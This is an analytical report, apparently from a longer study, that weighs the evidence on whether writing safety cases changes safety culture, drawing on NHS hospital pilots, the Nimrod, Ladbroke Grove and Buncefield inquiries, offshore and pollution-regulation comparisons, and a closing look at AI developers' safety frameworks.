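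Liberati and colleagues keep their interviewees anonymous, so it isn't clear how Southmead's board reacted. One participant recalled that the team at one hospital "very bravely" told the board that the safety case showed the hospital's processes were unsafe, and that this alerted people to the problems. The safety case gave the team an occasion to raise the problems and some evidence for them. Yet the word "bravely" suggests a culture in which staff did not normally expect to bring such news to the board.

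Other hazards never got that far. An observer at one meeting noted that staff discussed several changes they wanted to make, but knew some were impossible and "didn't even bother to write them down". A board reading the resulting safety case would not have learned everything the team knew.

When teams did act, they mostly changed how people worked. Liberati, Peerally and Dixon-Woods (2017), in *Learning from high risk industries may not be straightforward*, classified the 42 risk controls that four teams planned in the second phase. The American scale they used ranks removing or replacing a hazard highest, then engineering controls, then administrative measures such as training and new procedures. Only one control replaced a hazard, when a hospital switched from a mix of clot-prevention pumps to a single standard type. Six were engineering controls, such as software that blocked a prescription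 until a pharmacist had checked it. The other 35 were administrative.

The researchers doubt that this ranking suits hospitals, because training or a better handover can work very well if it fits the hazard. But they cite a review of responses to past incidents, in which 78% of the measures were administrative. Looking for hazards in advance seems to have led hospitals to much the same kinds of remedy as responding to past incidents.

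### The leaders' dilemma

Hospital executives already had a long list of problems that had injured patients, and the safety cases added problems that might injure patients in the future. One senior leader compared choosing between them to a council deciding where to put pedestrian crossings: "You're waiting for the fatality to occur". Known problems could easily take priority because they had caused harm and could do so again, while the new ones seemed theoretical.

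Safety cases are meant to break this habit, but the leaders had a point. A safety case covers only one pathway. It can show which hazards within kidney surgery are worst, but not how they compare with the hazards on a ward that nobody has assessed. Boards have a legal duty to act on risks they know about, so some leaders feared that a safety case would oblige them to spend money on whichever pathway happened to have one. One described the possible result as "a perfect patch in one part of the system" while everything else remained terrible. More safety cases would not necessarily help. Another leader thought a hospital could write hundreds, which would become meaningless because nobody would read them.

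Some leaders did not see what safety cases added, since their hospital already had a risk register. Others were more enthusiastic. One said a safety case would be easier to respond to than the safety data the board usually received, and that fixing an unsafe system would always take priority, whatever the cost pressures. The evaluators held only 15 interviews with senior leaders, too few to show how common each view was. A leader's promise in an interview to prioritize safety is also weaker evidence than a budget that funds it.

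Even willing leaders could not fix every problem, because staffing levels, incompatible computer systems and delays in discharging patients depended partly on organisations outside the hospital. This also made it difficult to say whether a risk was as low as reasonably practicable. A ward team might have done everything it could, while its hospital might have been able to do a little more and the health service as a whole a great deal more. The people who understood the hazards best did not control the hospitals' equipment or budgets, whereas the duty holder who writes an oil platform's safety case normally controls both.

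Liberati and colleagues suggest that leaders might have felt more pressure to reduce the risks if a regulator had required it. That seems likely for hazards within a hospital's control. But a regulator cannot make a hospital fill nursing posts when there are no nurses to hire, and closing an unsafe emergency department would also endanger patients.

The evaluation did not track participants' attitudes in the years after the programme, so its lasting effect on the teams is unclear. Staff who exposed a hazard and saw their board take it seriously may have become more willing to report the next one. If nothing changed, they may have concluded that looking for hazards was a waste of time or that management did not care. Most participants still thought well of safety cases at the end of the programme, which is evidence against widespread disillusion.

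### What the programme promised

Expectations for the programme had been high. The Health Foundation's *A proactive approach to safety management* (2013), published while the first eight teams were still at work, called the approach "really promising for healthcare" and the early evidence encouraging. Mark Sujan, who had led the foundation's cross-industry review and was part of the programme team, said safety cases could "radically change how we assess whether an organisation is safe".

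The article's main example was a team at the Royal United Hospital in Bath that wanted patients with Parkinson's disease to get their medication on time. The safety case approach had reportedly helped the team identify what evidence it would need for a credible argument. Woodcock and colleagues later found that data from the programme's only project on Parkinson's medication were unsuitable for their statistical analysis. Too few patients met the team's criteria to detect a change over time, and one of the six measures had no data. The team may well have known what kind of evidence it needed, but it did not collect enough of it.

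Other teams had similar trouble. One team timed how long patients waited for a test but recorded only the hour, not the date, so a four-hour wait looked the same as a 28-hour one. In the first phase, Woodcock and colleagues had data for 37 measures but could analyse only 19. Some teams claimed improvements without adequate statistics.

When teams saw how serious some hazards were, they were so eager to fix them that they started before taking baseline measurements, which is one reason data were missing. This is some of the clearest evidence in the evaluation that awareness changed behaviour, and it is based on what people did rather than what they reported about themselves. But without a baseline, nobody could show whether the changes had worked.

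In the second phase, two hospitals aimed partly to develop the safety case method itself, one by applying it to surgery and the other by testing it as a way to give assurance. Both teams stalled after diagnosing the hazards and put no risk controls in place. Only one safety case was missing from the whole programme, so at least one of these hospitals must have produced a safety case without controlling any of the risks in it.

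The 2013 article also argued that safety cases would seem less daunting to staff because they deal with hypothetical failures, for which nobody is to blame. This is plausible, but leaders also found it easy to postpone dealing with the hazards because the failures were hypothetical.

The Health Foundation paid for both the programme and its evaluation, which makes the critical findings more credible. In a later summary, it accepted that local teams are limited in what they can achieve unless somebody acts on problems beyond their control. It compared setting ambitious safety goals without investing in better systems to telling drivers to be careful without providing traffic lights.

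### The reply from Sujan and Habli

Sujan and his colleague Ibrahim Habli responded to the study in an editorial, *Changing the patient safety mindset* (2024), and declared that both had been part of the Safer Clinical Systems team. According to a summary by the charity Patient Safety Learning, they still think safety cases would be a valuable addition to patient safety work. They ask in the title whether the method can help people think differently.

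Sujan and Habli (2021) had described the thinking they wanted to change in an earlier article, *Safety cases for digital health innovations*. They wrote that much work on patient safety reacts to harm, when it should look for risks in how hospitals organise care. They recommended using safety cases, at least at first, to improve services rather than as a legal requirement. They also cited a Health Foundation working group, which had suggested that safety cases could improve safety culture. But the group included people who had developed safety cases in the programme, and the evaluators did not measure this effect.

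The field study supports Sujan and Habli on the clinical teams. Team members who were used to dealing with incidents one at a time began to look at whole pathways and ask what could go wrong. The change was much less consistent among senior leaders, who decided what to fund. Whether safety cases changed the hospitals' safety culture therefore depends on whose thinking is included in that culture, though a change that doesn't reach the board is limited.

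### Safety cases for health software

Safety cases are compulsory in one part of English health care, health information technology. Two national standards require a "clinical safety case", DCB 0129 from manufacturers and DCB 0160 from the organisations that use their products. The requirement for manufacturers dates from 2013. In principle the standards supply the outside pressure that the nine hospitals lacked, but Sujan and Habli reported in 2021 that the authorities enforced them only for systems that connect directly to the national infrastructure.

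Sujan and Habli cite a review of clinical safety cases submitted to NHS Digital, which issued the standards. The review found that many organisations struggled to define what their software did and how it would fit into local care. An organisation that cannot define these things is unlikely to find the hazards. The difficulty might still be useful if it prompted people to find out, but the review examined documents, so it could not show whether this happened.

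A national investigation of "smart" infusion pumps found much the same lack of understanding. These pumps use a digital drug library, which hospital teams often develop themselves. In 2020, the Healthcare Safety Investigation Branch described organisations that did not properly understand who would use the pumps or how the pumps would work with other computer systems. A doctor could confuse drug concentrations, for example, if the hospital's library was not standard. The investigators suggested that hospitals use safety cases to show they had dealt with such risks.

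Sujan and Habli agree that a safety case could have made hospitals consider these questions, but they do not claim that it would have. They say that most health systems do not meet an Australian report's five conditions for a successful safety case regime, which overlap with Wilkinson's. They warn that hospitals could misunderstand or misuse the method and fail to make care safer. To prevent this, they call for rigorous evaluation of safety cases, more training for staff and regulators, and an agreed way to justify decisions about risk.

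They also see an opportunity to study whether safety cases prevent harm. Major accidents are usually too rare for statistics to show this, but patients suffer harm often enough for such a study to be feasible. Infusion pumps would be an obvious place to start, since the FDA first proposed safety cases for them in 2010. When Sujan and Habli wrote in 2021, nobody had evaluated whether reported pump incidents had become less common.

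## What accident inquiries found

Major accidents are rare, but each tends to get a very thorough inquiry. Investigators read the internal reports, question the people who signed them and compare the safety case with the system it described. The surveys and most of the interview studies were far less detailed.

### The loss of Nimrod XV230

The Nimrod was a British reconnaissance aircraft developed from the Comet airliner. On 2 September 2006, Nimrod XV230 refuelled in mid-air over southern Afghanistan. Haddon-Cave (2013), in *Leadership & Culture, Principles & Professionalism, Simplicity & Safety*, recounts that the crew received a fire warning within 90 seconds of finishing. The fire was in a part of the lower fuselage that they could not reach and that had no automatic fire suppression. The pilots turned for Kandahar airfield, but the aircraft exploded about six minutes after the warning,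 killing all 14 people on board.

The defence secretary asked Haddon-Cave, then a senior barrister, to examine the wider causes, and *The Nimrod Review* appeared in October 2009. Its executive summary, available in Parallel Project Training's *Haddon Cave Report Into The Loss Of RAF Nimrod Xv230*, concludes that fuel most likely overflowed during refuelling and caught fire on a duct carrying very hot air. The danger had built up over 20 years, as the aircraft's makers fitted the duct in about 1969, connected an extra air-conditioning unit to it in about 1979 and added permanent refuelling equipment in about 1989.

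The Military Aviation Authority's *Manual of Air System Safety Cases*, guidance from the regulator set up after the review, says it is at least as likely as not that nothing on board broke. The overflow valve and the duct both worked as designed. A safety case should be good at catching this kind of hazard, because the danger came from how working parts were arranged, and inspecting each part separately would not have revealed it.

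### Four years of work

Regulations of September 2002 required safety cases for military aircraft. Work on the Nimrod's safety case ran from April 2001 to March 2005 and cost more than £400,000, according to a passage of the review quoted in the London Review of Books' *Normalisation of Deviance*. BAE Systems, the successor to the companies that had designed the aircraft, carried out the first two phases. The Ministry of Defence's Nimrod project team carried out the third, and QinetiQ, a defence technology company, was the independent adviser.

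The review found a widespread assumption among those involved that the Nimrod was "safe anyway" because it had flown successfully for 30 years. People who believe this have little reason to search hard for hazards, and work on the safety case became a paperwork exercise. The aircraft's record was not spotless either, as the Military Aviation Authority mentions an earlier Nimrod whose crew had to ditch after a fire they could not put out.

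BAE left 40% of the hazards "open" and 30% "unclassified", often with only a vague recommendation for further work. Hazard H73, the risk of a fire caused by the hot duct, was both open and unclassified. BAE had a customer waiting for a completed safety case, and at handover meetings in 2004 it gave the impression that it had finished the job. The review found that it deliberately did not disclose how much remained. The hospital team that studied kidney patients also finished with serious hazards uncontrolled, but it put this in writing.

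The ministry's team put a relatively junior person in charge of the project, with little supervision, and did not read BAE's reports carefully. It then assessed the outstanding hazards itself and rated H73 "tolerable". Air Commodore George Baber, who led the team, told the inquest that they had graded the chance of an explosion in that compartment as "improbable". According to Army Technology, he said a higher grade would have led to further action.

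QinetiQ sent an inadequately briefed representative to the critical handover meeting and later endorsed BAE's work without reading any of the reports. Haddon-Cave (2017), in *Zen and the Art of Safety Case Maintenance in the Post-Nimrod World*, says the sign-off took place during a PowerPoint session. The Boeing 787's battery had gone through a similar series of endorsements.

### What the safety case got wrong

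The Military Aviation Authority lists several places where the safety case did not match the aircraft:

| What the safety case said | What was true |
|---|---|
| A fire detection and suppression system protected the compartment. | The compartment had neither. |
| The hot duct was in use only while the engines were starting. | It was routinely in use throughout the flight. |
| Insulation kept the surface of the ducts cooler than the air inside. | The insulation had gaps, and some of it was in poor condition. |
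| A fuel coupling would leak once in a million flying hours. | The fleet had 30 such leaks a year in 1988, and about one a fortnight by 2006. |

The safety case also missed that the overflow valve was just ahead of the compartment. Earlier flights had shown that fuel could escape from the valve during refuelling, run back along the fuselage and seep in again further aft.

People who flew or maintained Nimrods could have corrected most of these errors quickly. But nobody at RAF Kinloss, where the fleet was based, helped to write the safety case, and Haddon-Cave says very few people there knew it existed. Only one computer terminal, at a BAE site in Chadderton, gave full access to it. BAE's engineers may have learned something from their four years of work, but the crews and maintainers could not have learned anything from it.

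The safety case may even have reduced awareness. As the Military Aviation Authority points out, anyone who believed that the compartment had fire suppression would have had less reason to consider the risk of fire there. In November 2004 a duct of the same kind ruptured on another Nimrod, which Haddon-Cave wrote should have been a "wake up call". Rae and Alexander would expect people who had just approved a reassuring analysis to discount such a warning. However, Haddon-Cave also found that fuel leaks in the 1970s and 1980s had caused no alarm. Those leaks happened long before the safety case was written, so the safety case cannot have been the original source of the complacency.

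The accident review puts more weight on changes at the ministry. After a defence review in 1998, the ministry's logistics organisation had to cut costs by 20% in five years, and officers shifted their attention from airworthiness to budgets. A chapter of the accident review reproduced by UKMAMS OBA, a veterans' association, adds that managers did not monitor trends in fuel leaks or analyse past duct failures. A 1998 report on the Nimrod had warned them about the conflict between shrinking resources and growing demands. The safety culture was therefore already deteriorating when work on the safety case began. The requirement to produce a safety case did not reverse the decline, and the finished document made it harder to see.

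### "Paper safety" and risk cases

Haddon-Cave thought the Nimrod safety case was a severe example of a common problem. He listed a dozen shortcomings in military safety cases generally. Consultants who might never have seen the aircraft padded the documents to justify their invoices and give the documents a "thud factor". Some firms had secretaries prepare them. The documents gave trivial hazards as much attention as catastrophic ones, and they described old aircraft as designed, ignoring decades of wear. He called the result a culture of "paper safety" at the expense of real safety.

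Besides the new name, "risk case", he recommended that the armed forces and their regulator write the documents themselves, with a major role for front-line operators and maintainers. Each type of aircraft would have a single concise risk case for its whole life, backed by one risk register. He also proposed a modest new definition, "reasonable confirmation that risks are managed" to a level as low as reasonably practicable.

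Involving maintainers would probably have helped XV230 most, because they could have told BAE how often fuel couplings leaked, whereas renaming the safety case would not have given BAE that information. Bringing the work in-house looks less certain to help. Haddon-Cave said in a 2017 speech that the Nimrod safety case was entirely outsourced, but according to his own review, the ministry's team carried out the last phase and rated the fire risk tolerable.

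Haddon-Cave criticised safety cases but did not want to abolish them. In 2017 he called them "invaluable" when used properly, and his review concludes that a competent one would have saved XV230. The facts in the table support his view that the writers could have found the hazard. BAE had already listed it, the leak records existed, and a visit to the aircraft would have shown that the compartment had no fire suppression. Leveson uses the Nimrod as evidence against safety cases, but one could therefore reply that this one failed because nobody did the work it required.

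However, finding the hazard would have saved the aircraft only if the ministry, which was cutting costs at the time, had then paid to fix it or restricted how the Nimrod flew. A simple hazard log, checked by maintainers, might have exposed the same danger without any safety argument. A ministry deciding whether to require safety cases also needs to know how careful they will usually be, not only that a careful one would have worked for the Nimrod. Haddon-Cave believed that careless ones were common in the armed forces.

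### Ladbroke Grove

Haddon-Cave acknowledged that many of his criticisms were old, and he took several from the Ladbroke Grove rail inquiry. On 5 October 1999, a Thames Trains driver passed a red signal at Ladbroke Grove in west London and collided with an express, killing 31 people. According to Thompsons Solicitors, it was the ninth time in just over five years that a driver had passed that signal at red.

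Lord Cullen, who had also investigated Piper Alpha, led the inquiry. In the first part of his report, he found "a lamentable failure" by Railtrack, which controlled the track, to respond to two earlier incidents. The Independent reported that he also found confusion because Railtrack had many groups dealing with similar issues. The second part, in September 2001, covered safety management and regulation. The government immediately accepted all 74 of its recommendations, according to Railway Gazette's *Safety regulation to be expanded*.

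Eight drivers had already shown that the signal was dangerous, so someone needed to take responsibility for changing it, more than anyone needed a better hazard analysis. The accident also counts against the arrangement that the Health Foundation's reviewers had thought promising, in which Railtrack examined the train operators' safety cases. Railtrack had at least as much reason to deal with its own signal as to read those documents carefully, but had left it unchanged.

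Haddon-Cave recounts that several witnesses told Cullen railway safety cases were not influencing the people who ran the trains. Mr Brown, an assistant chief inspector of railways, called the use of outside consultants to write them "completely ineffective". He thought safety messages failed to reach staff largely because managers had not involved them and had produced documents that staff could not use. Major Holden, a former railway inspector, said that auditors followed paper trails and rarely asked whether the safety case was adequate.

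These are the opinions of experienced people, much like those in the interview studies. More revealingly, some senior executives said they had been surprised at how valuable their employees' contributions were, which suggests that they had not expected much. Entec, a consultancy that Cullen commissioned to write a report, argued that employees who help to produce a safety case feel that it belongs to them and become more committed to it, which is a plausible prediction about culture but not a measurement of it.

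Cullen himself wanted safety cases to be shorter, with the details of each risk kept elsewhere. For culture, however, his first priority was leadership.

### Buncefield

The safety document at Buncefield, an oil depot north of London, described the depot as better run than it was.

Early on 11 December 2005, the gauge on a petrol tank at the depot stuck while the tank was filling. It had been sticking intermittently since August. A backup switch should have stopped the flow, but it failed because nobody had fitted the padlock needed to hold its test lever in the right position. More than 250,000 litres of petrol escaped, and the vapour exploded. The blast injured over 40 people, and the fire burned for five days.

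British law required large depots to submit a "safety report", which serves much the same purpose as a safety case. The legal operator of the Buncefield depot, Hertfordshire Oil Storage, was a joint venture between Total and Chevron with a board of directors but no employees. A contractor wrote its safety report, and the board, which met twice a year, never scrutinised it. The COMAH Competent Authority's *Buncefield*, the joint report of the two British regulators responsible for major hazards, compares the safety report with what happened on the site. The safety report said that a risk assessment had led to a critical review of the list of essential parts, but staff had compiled the list without any clear rationale. The safety report also required a formal check before anyone replaced critical equipment, but nobody considered one when the backup switch was replaced in 2004.

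The regulators concluded that the company had "missed an ideal opportunity to look critically" at its own arrangements. They believed directors who took more interest would have noticed that parts of the report were "aspirational". The directors instead had unjustified confidence in the site and delayed hiring another supervisor. Staff were under growing pressure as more fuel passed through the depot, and keeping the fuel moving had become the main concern.

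The lesson from Buncefield is more about whether anyone follows the argument than about how good it is. The regulators say the explosion might well not have happened if the site had put into practice the safety manual it received from Total's head office. Wilkinson had seen similarly flattering documents offshore. Independent auditors had visited Buncefield, but they checked whether a safety system was in place, not whether staff used it or whether it worked.

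The Joint Research Centre's workshop notes, *Highlights of our Buncefield Discussion* (2018), record that the Health and Safety Executive had not finished assessing the safety report two years or more after receiving it, though they mark the length of the delay with a question mark. If the notes are right, neither the board nor the regulator had properly examined the report. The regulator later helped to write the official account of what the operator did wrong.

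### Selection and hindsight

The Buncefield report says that a major incident gives a regulator "a unique opportunity" to examine how a site is managed. The main weakness of inquiries as evidence is that sites without major incidents do not get the same scrutiny.

Suppose one of 100 similar depots explodes, and investigators discover that its directors never read the safety report. If the directors of 60 other depots never read theirs either, this is weak evidence about why that depot exploded. If only two other boards had not read theirs, it is much stronger evidence. The inquiry's findings about the exploded depot would be the same in both cases. Comparing accidents with one another does not solve the problem, because it leaves out the sites that had no accident. Haddon-Cave found 12 parallels between the organisational causes of the Nimrod and Columbia disasters, and the Buncefield regulators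 saw similar failings at a refinery in Texas and a gas plant in Australia, but every case they compared was an accident.

Inquiry reports also make safety cases look less effective than they are, because inquiries are held only after accidents and so miss the accidents that safety cases prevent. For example, the oil company Wilkinson describes found its unprotected pipework before there was a fire, so there was no inquiry.

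Hindsight bias is the tendency to see an event as more predictable once it has happened. Investigators know which hazard killed people, but the writers of the safety case had a long list of hazards and did not know which one would. Baber told the inquest that his team would not have passed the Nimrod as safe if it had known in 2004 what it knew later, according to a BBC report copied into the forum thread *Nimrod crash in Afghanistan Tech/Info/Discussion (NOT condolences)*.

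One way to allow for hindsight is to ask which faults a careful reader could have found before the accident. Such a reader could have found most of the faults in the Nimrod safety case, including that a fire suppression system did not exist and that QinetiQ had endorsed reports it had not read. The rating of H73 is less clear because it required a judgement about probability, though the team could have checked the leak figures at the time. At Buncefield, the regulators accept that the explosion was far more severe than anyone could reasonably have anticipated. It would be unfair to blame the safety report for not predicting its force, but staff already knew that the gauge kept sticking.

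Inquiries can also be wrong about causes. BAE responded to the review by saying the cause of the accident "will never finally be determined", according to the Business & Human Rights Resource Centre. Enemy forces had cut short the examination of the crash site, and most of the wreckage later disappeared. This uncertainty matters less for the safety case than it might seem, because every fuel source the review considered viable involved the same hot duct. The review's language about "complacency, and cynicism" deserves more caution, because attitudes are harder to establish than leak rates, especially when witnesses know that the inquiry may blame them by name.

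Routine audits of aircraft that have not crashed are a better guide than accident inquiries to how common poor safety cases are. The Military Aviation Authority carried out such audits after the Nimrod review. Research it commissioned, reported in October 2016, found that people still had a poor understanding of how to develop and use a good safety case. According to the Authority's manual, safety cases were "all too often" stores of evidence with no argument to connect them, but the manual gives no figures. The manual still uses the name "safety case". The Office for Nuclear Regulation now gives its own inspectors an appendix on the Nimrod's failings.

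## Comparisons between regulatory regimes and over time

Accident inquiries leave out the sites where nothing went wrong, but statistics can include them. A researcher could compare accident rates before and after a country introduced safety cases, or between that country and countries with other rules. The comparisons most relevant to safety cases are weak, and the best study is about toxic chemicals.

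### Offshore safety in Britain, Norway and the United States

Before the Deepwater Horizon disaster in 2010, American offshore regulators relied mainly on detailed rules that required several layers of safety equipment. Britain already had its safety case regime, and Norway had a similar one. Economists call both regimes "management-based" regulation, in which the regulator requires analysis and planning but leaves most of the solutions to the company.

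Lori Bennear, an economist at Duke University, reviewed the three countries' regimes in *Offshore Oil and Gas Drilling* (2015). She found good theoretical reasons for management-based rules but little data. The existing data "call into question the superiority" of these rules over detailed ones. This weakens the view that safety cases are obviously superior, but it doesn't show that they fail.

Supporters have not had much better evidence. At a US Chemical Safety Board hearing after Deepwater Horizon, representatives from Britain, Norway and Australia all said that safety cases had made a large disaster less likely. Bennear noted in *Beyond Belts and Suspenders*, a Duke University blog post from about 2011, that the representatives relied almost entirely on anecdotes and on a limited analysis of near misses that they had not fully disclosed. The North Sea figures that Wilkinson cited against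 Leveson begin too late to show a change, and the 70% fall in risk at 13 British installations was calculated rather than measured from accident counts.

Each obvious way to measure safety has its own problem. Deaths are hard to hide, but one disaster can kill more people than decades of ordinary accidents. If the average for an earlier period includes the 167 deaths on Piper Alpha, the years that follow look safe by comparison.

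A long period without a disaster is also weak evidence that a regulation works. Suppose an industry has one disaster every 20 years on average, and disasters happen independently of one another. The chance of having none in the 20 years after a new regulation is 37% if the regulation has no effect and 61% if it halves the rate.

Injuries are common enough to count, but *Designing Safety Regulations for High-Hazard Industries* (National Academies, 2018) warns that preventing ordinary workplace injuries may do little to prevent explosions and fires.

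Gas leaks are a better indicator, since a leak can lead directly to a fire. Norway's regulator tracks them, along with fires and losses of well control. But the number of recorded leaks depends on what companies must report and how willing their staff are to do so, so a regime with stricter reporting may look worse than it is. If old pipework leaks more, leaks may also increase as platforms age, even while companies manage the platforms better, and a country with newer platforms may look good whatever its rules.

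Before-and-after comparisons are also difficult because, according to Bennear's review, countries adopted management-based rules after a significant accident in their own waters. Safety records usually improve after an exceptionally bad year, even if nobody changes anything. The shock of the accident may also make people more careful for a while. The National Academies report in their study of offshore safety culture that changes made in response to a catastrophe are often short-lived. An improvement that lasted for decades would therefore be better evidence for the rules than one that lasted five years, but equipment and companies also change over decades.

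Comparing countries avoids some of these problems but adds others. Most offshore drilling contractors work internationally, so a rig in American waters may belong to a company that has written British safety cases for years. The regimes have also become more alike. Since Deepwater Horizon, American operators have had to run a safety and environmental management system, which includes analysing hazards.

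Inspection still differs a great deal between countries. American inspectors make more than 20,000 inspections a year, often visiting several facilities in a day with a checklist. The British and Norwegian regulators employ many technical specialists, examine companies' plans before work starts and make long visits to facilities. If British platforms leaked less than American ones, the reason might be inspection rather than safety cases.

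Comparing more countries would not necessarily separate the effect of regulation from other differences between them. A 2025 study of airlines in 70 countries found better safety records where regulation was stricter and legal enforcement stronger, but those countries also had better aviation infrastructure, which could prevent accidents by itself.

### Laws that require a plan

The best evidence on a similar duty comes from American factories. In the 1990s, 14 states passed laws requiring manufacturing plants to review their production processes and set goals and procedures for reducing the risk from toxic chemicals. The laws did not specify how plants should reduce the risk or by how much.

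Bennear (2007), in *Are management-based regulations effective?*, treated these laws as a natural experiment. She followed just over 31,000 plants through the Toxics Release Inventory, a national register of the toxic chemicals that plants release, and compared changes at plants covered by a planning law with changes at plants that were not. The covered plants reduced their total releases more and were more likely to take steps to reduce pollution at its source.

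This is much stronger evidence than the offshore comparisons. Plants release chemicals every year, so there is something to measure even when nothing goes wrong. The comparison plants went through the same national recessions and changes in federal law. Because Bennear compared changes, a plant that had always been dirtier than its neighbours would not distort the result. But the states chose whether to adopt a law. If those that did also put more pressure on polluters in other ways, that may explain some of the improvement.

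*The Impact of Quasi-Regulatory Mechanisms on Polluting Behavior* also used differences in when states adopted pollution-prevention programmes and what the programmes involved, and found strong evidence that such programmes can affect pollution. It noted that closer monitoring could raise or lower reported releases, depending on how well regulators can check the reports.

Reporting could have exaggerated the benefits in Bennear's study too. Plants have to report a chemical only above a threshold, so a plant that falls just below it disappears from the figures, as though it had stopped polluting. *Regulating Pollution Through Information Disclosure* (Stavins and Miller, 2004), a progress report on the project behind Bennear's study, describes a companion analysis of Massachusetts, which had a planning law. In that analysis, up to 40% of the state's apparent decline in releases may have come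 from this effect. The same problem exists in states without planning laws, so it would bias Bennear's comparison only if it were more common in states that had them. It is more a reason to doubt the size of the benefit than to doubt that there was one.

A pollution-prevention plan sets out how a plant will reduce a risk, while a safety case has to argue that the remaining risk is acceptable, often to a reviewer who can stop the company from operating. Factory managers can also see from their purchasing records whether they are using less solvent, and using less may save them money, whereas the managers of an oil platform cannot see whether an explosion has become less likely, and preventing one may cost them a great deal.

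Bennear's result therefore supports the idea that making companies examine their own operations can change what they do, but it does not show that writing a safety argument adds anything. The hospital study gave similar evidence, since its teams learned mostly from mapping their work and looking for hazards. Bennear also did not measure awareness or culture. A plant could have cut its releases because one engineer found a cheaper process, without anyone else learning much.

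### The National Academies' assessment

The National Academies committee looked at pipelines and offshore oil and gas in the United States, Canada, Britain and Norway. It concluded that management-based regulation is associated with lower risk in some settings, but that the effect on behaviour may be hard to sustain. Managers may at first think about problems they had ignored, but once they have solved the easy ones, the planning can turn into paperwork, which some people in the offshore industry call "pencil-whipping". The committee cites Bennear's 2007 study among its sources for this concern.

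Some companies avoid the duty altogether. The committee describes a study of risk management plans for hazardous chemicals, which found that some smaller firms moved chemicals off-site to stay below the regulatory threshold. Some of the chemicals ended up in unsafe storage, so the rule increased the risk.

Regulators also disagree about how much to prescribe. The American pipeline regulator at first let companies design their own risk programmes, then added more detailed requirements because of concerns about some companies' safety and complaints that the rules were ambiguous. The British and Norwegian offshore regulators have kept their requirements looser because they fear that too much direction would make companies less committed to managing safety themselves. This claim about culture is worth testing because, if it is right, rules that make safety cases easier to write and check could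 also make them less useful.

The National Academies committee writes in its summary that claims about the advantages of different kinds of regulation are "too often anecdotal" and that systematic research is lacking. Management-based rules presume that steady attention to risk makes disasters less likely, even if nobody can prove it. That presumption may be a reasonable basis for regulation, since a government cannot wait for enough disasters to test it. But it does not show whether safety cases or some other kind of analysis would best direct that attention.

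### What changes safety culture

*A Targeted Review of Safety Culture Interventions* (Beckel, Yetter and Worthington, 2026), prepared for the US Federal Aviation Administration, covers peer-reviewed research published since 2001 on attempts to change safety culture. The most successful programmes usually combined several methods, involved employees and had visible support from managers.

Some of the best results came from changing how supervisors talk to workers. In a 2002 study by Dov Zohar, supervisors received weekly feedback on the share of their conversations with workers that were about safety. That share rose from 9% to 58% in eight weeks, and earplug use rose from 25% to 73%. Both were still near those levels five months later. Safety climate improved and injuries fell, while in the control group climate did not change and injuries rose.

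At Union Pacific, an American railway, workers observed one another and gave feedback without blame, and managers and workers used the results to fix wider problems. Risky behaviour fell by 80%, and derailments and incidents fell by 81%. A similar programme failed at Amtrak, partly because it excluded supervisors and managers from the steering committee.

No requirement to write a safety argument appears among the interventions that Beckel and colleagues describe. A few of them did involve new duties to record or plan:

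| Intervention | Result |
|---|---|
| Two industrial plants required staff to report near misses and minor incidents, and supervisors discussed the patterns with workers. | Reporting rose and serious injuries fell, but only at the plant whose leaders were strongly committed. |
| Brazilian construction sites included safety in their daily and weekly work plans. | Planning became more reliable, but it did little to stop people breaking safety rules. |
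| Three Swedish construction sites received training in how to plan structured meetings before work began. | Safety climate got worse, while it improved at three comparison sites. |

The Swedish result is the most worrying for supporters of safety cases. The researchers suspected that workers saw the meetings as an attempt to make them work faster. Two of the three sites had also had layoffs and changes of management, so the meetings may not have caused the result. Still, planning for safety does not automatically convince workers that managers care about it. The near-miss scheme is more encouraging, though its results also seem to have depended on leadership.

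Beckel and colleagues sorted the research by ten traits of a good safety culture and found no interventions for two of them, a questioning attitude (which includes staying alert to doubtful assumptions) and systematic decision-making. Safety cases seem most likely to improve these two traits, so the review does not test the most plausible claim about how safety cases affect culture. The researchers did not search specifically for safety cases, and they may have missed relevant work in engineering journals. They also warn that many of the studies had no control group, that few followed people for long, and that journals tend to publish successes.

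*Implementation of safety management systems (SMS) in healthcare* (de Bell, Zhelev and colleagues, 2026) reviewed five countries and found that only the Netherlands had explicitly adopted such a system. From 2008 to 2012, every Dutch public hospital had to introduce a certified safety management system, which included assessing risks in advance. The hospitals also received guidelines on ten dangers, such as mixing up patients.

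Potentially preventable harm to patients fell by 45% between 2008 and 2011/2012. After researchers adjusted for differences between patients and for their grouping within hospitals, the decrease was 30% and no longer statistically significant. Even if the decrease was real, the guidelines could have caused it. Every public hospital took part at once, so there was no comparison group, much as with British offshore platforms in 1993.

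De Bell and colleagues also cite a 2012 review of aviation, shipping and railways, which concluded that safety management systems had reduced accidents. This finding does not show whether safety cases contributed, because such systems include training, incident reporting, audits and clear responsibilities, all of which a company can have without writing a safety case.

### Where the causal chain has evidence

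The evidence for the chain that runs from a safety case requirement to fewer accidents is very uneven.

| Link | Best evidence | Strength |
|---|---|---|
| A duty to analyse risks and plan changes what companies do. | Bennear's comparison of American factories | Measured effect, but for pollution plans |
| Writing a safety case makes people more aware of hazards. | Interviews, the faults found at QNX and the hospital field study | Neither a measured effect nor a correlation |
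| That awareness changes decisions. | Individual examples, such as the new valves on Wilkinson's oil platform | Neither |
| Better decisions become habits and change the culture. | None for safety cases, though feedback to supervisors has improved climate | Neither |
| A better culture prevents accidents. | Meta-analyses, and offshore studies of gas and oil leaks | Mostly correlation |
| Safety case regimes lead to fewer accidents overall. | Comparisons of offshore regimes | Neither, because the data are too weak |

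Zohar's experiment comes closest to strengthening the evidence for a link between culture and accidents, because safety climate improved and injuries fell in the same group. But the workers also wore earplugs more often and heard more about safety from their supervisors, and either change could have prevented injuries without a deeper change in culture.

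## What AI developers have written and what researchers say it did to them

AI companies have only recently begun to write documents like safety cases, and a few of the people involved have described how the work affected their thinking. Their accounts are some evidence of whether writing such a document makes people more aware of hazards.

### Who has to write what

Developers of frontier AI, the most capable general-purpose models, mostly set their own rules. Bengio, Clare and colleagues (2025), in *International AI Safety Report*, found that at least 12 companies had a safety framework by November 2025, more than twice as many as a year earlier. A framework is a company's general plan for testing its models and limiting their risks. A safety case covers one system and, as Buhl and colleagues explain, must also show why following the framework makes that system safe enough.

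Google DeepMind has made the clearest commitment to safety cases. In February 2025, it said it would write one for models that reach certain levels of dangerous capability, and would make such a model generally available only if a corporate governance body approved the case (Google DeepMind, 2025). That September, it extended these reviews to some large internal deployments.

Anthropic publishes risk reports instead of safety cases. These describe the risks a developer finds in its models but need not argue that the models are safe. Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.4* (2026) requires a report every three to six months, and each must explain why the company thinks the benefits justify the risks. The 2025 version of OpenAI's Preparedness Framework calls for separate reports on a model's capabilities and its safeguards.

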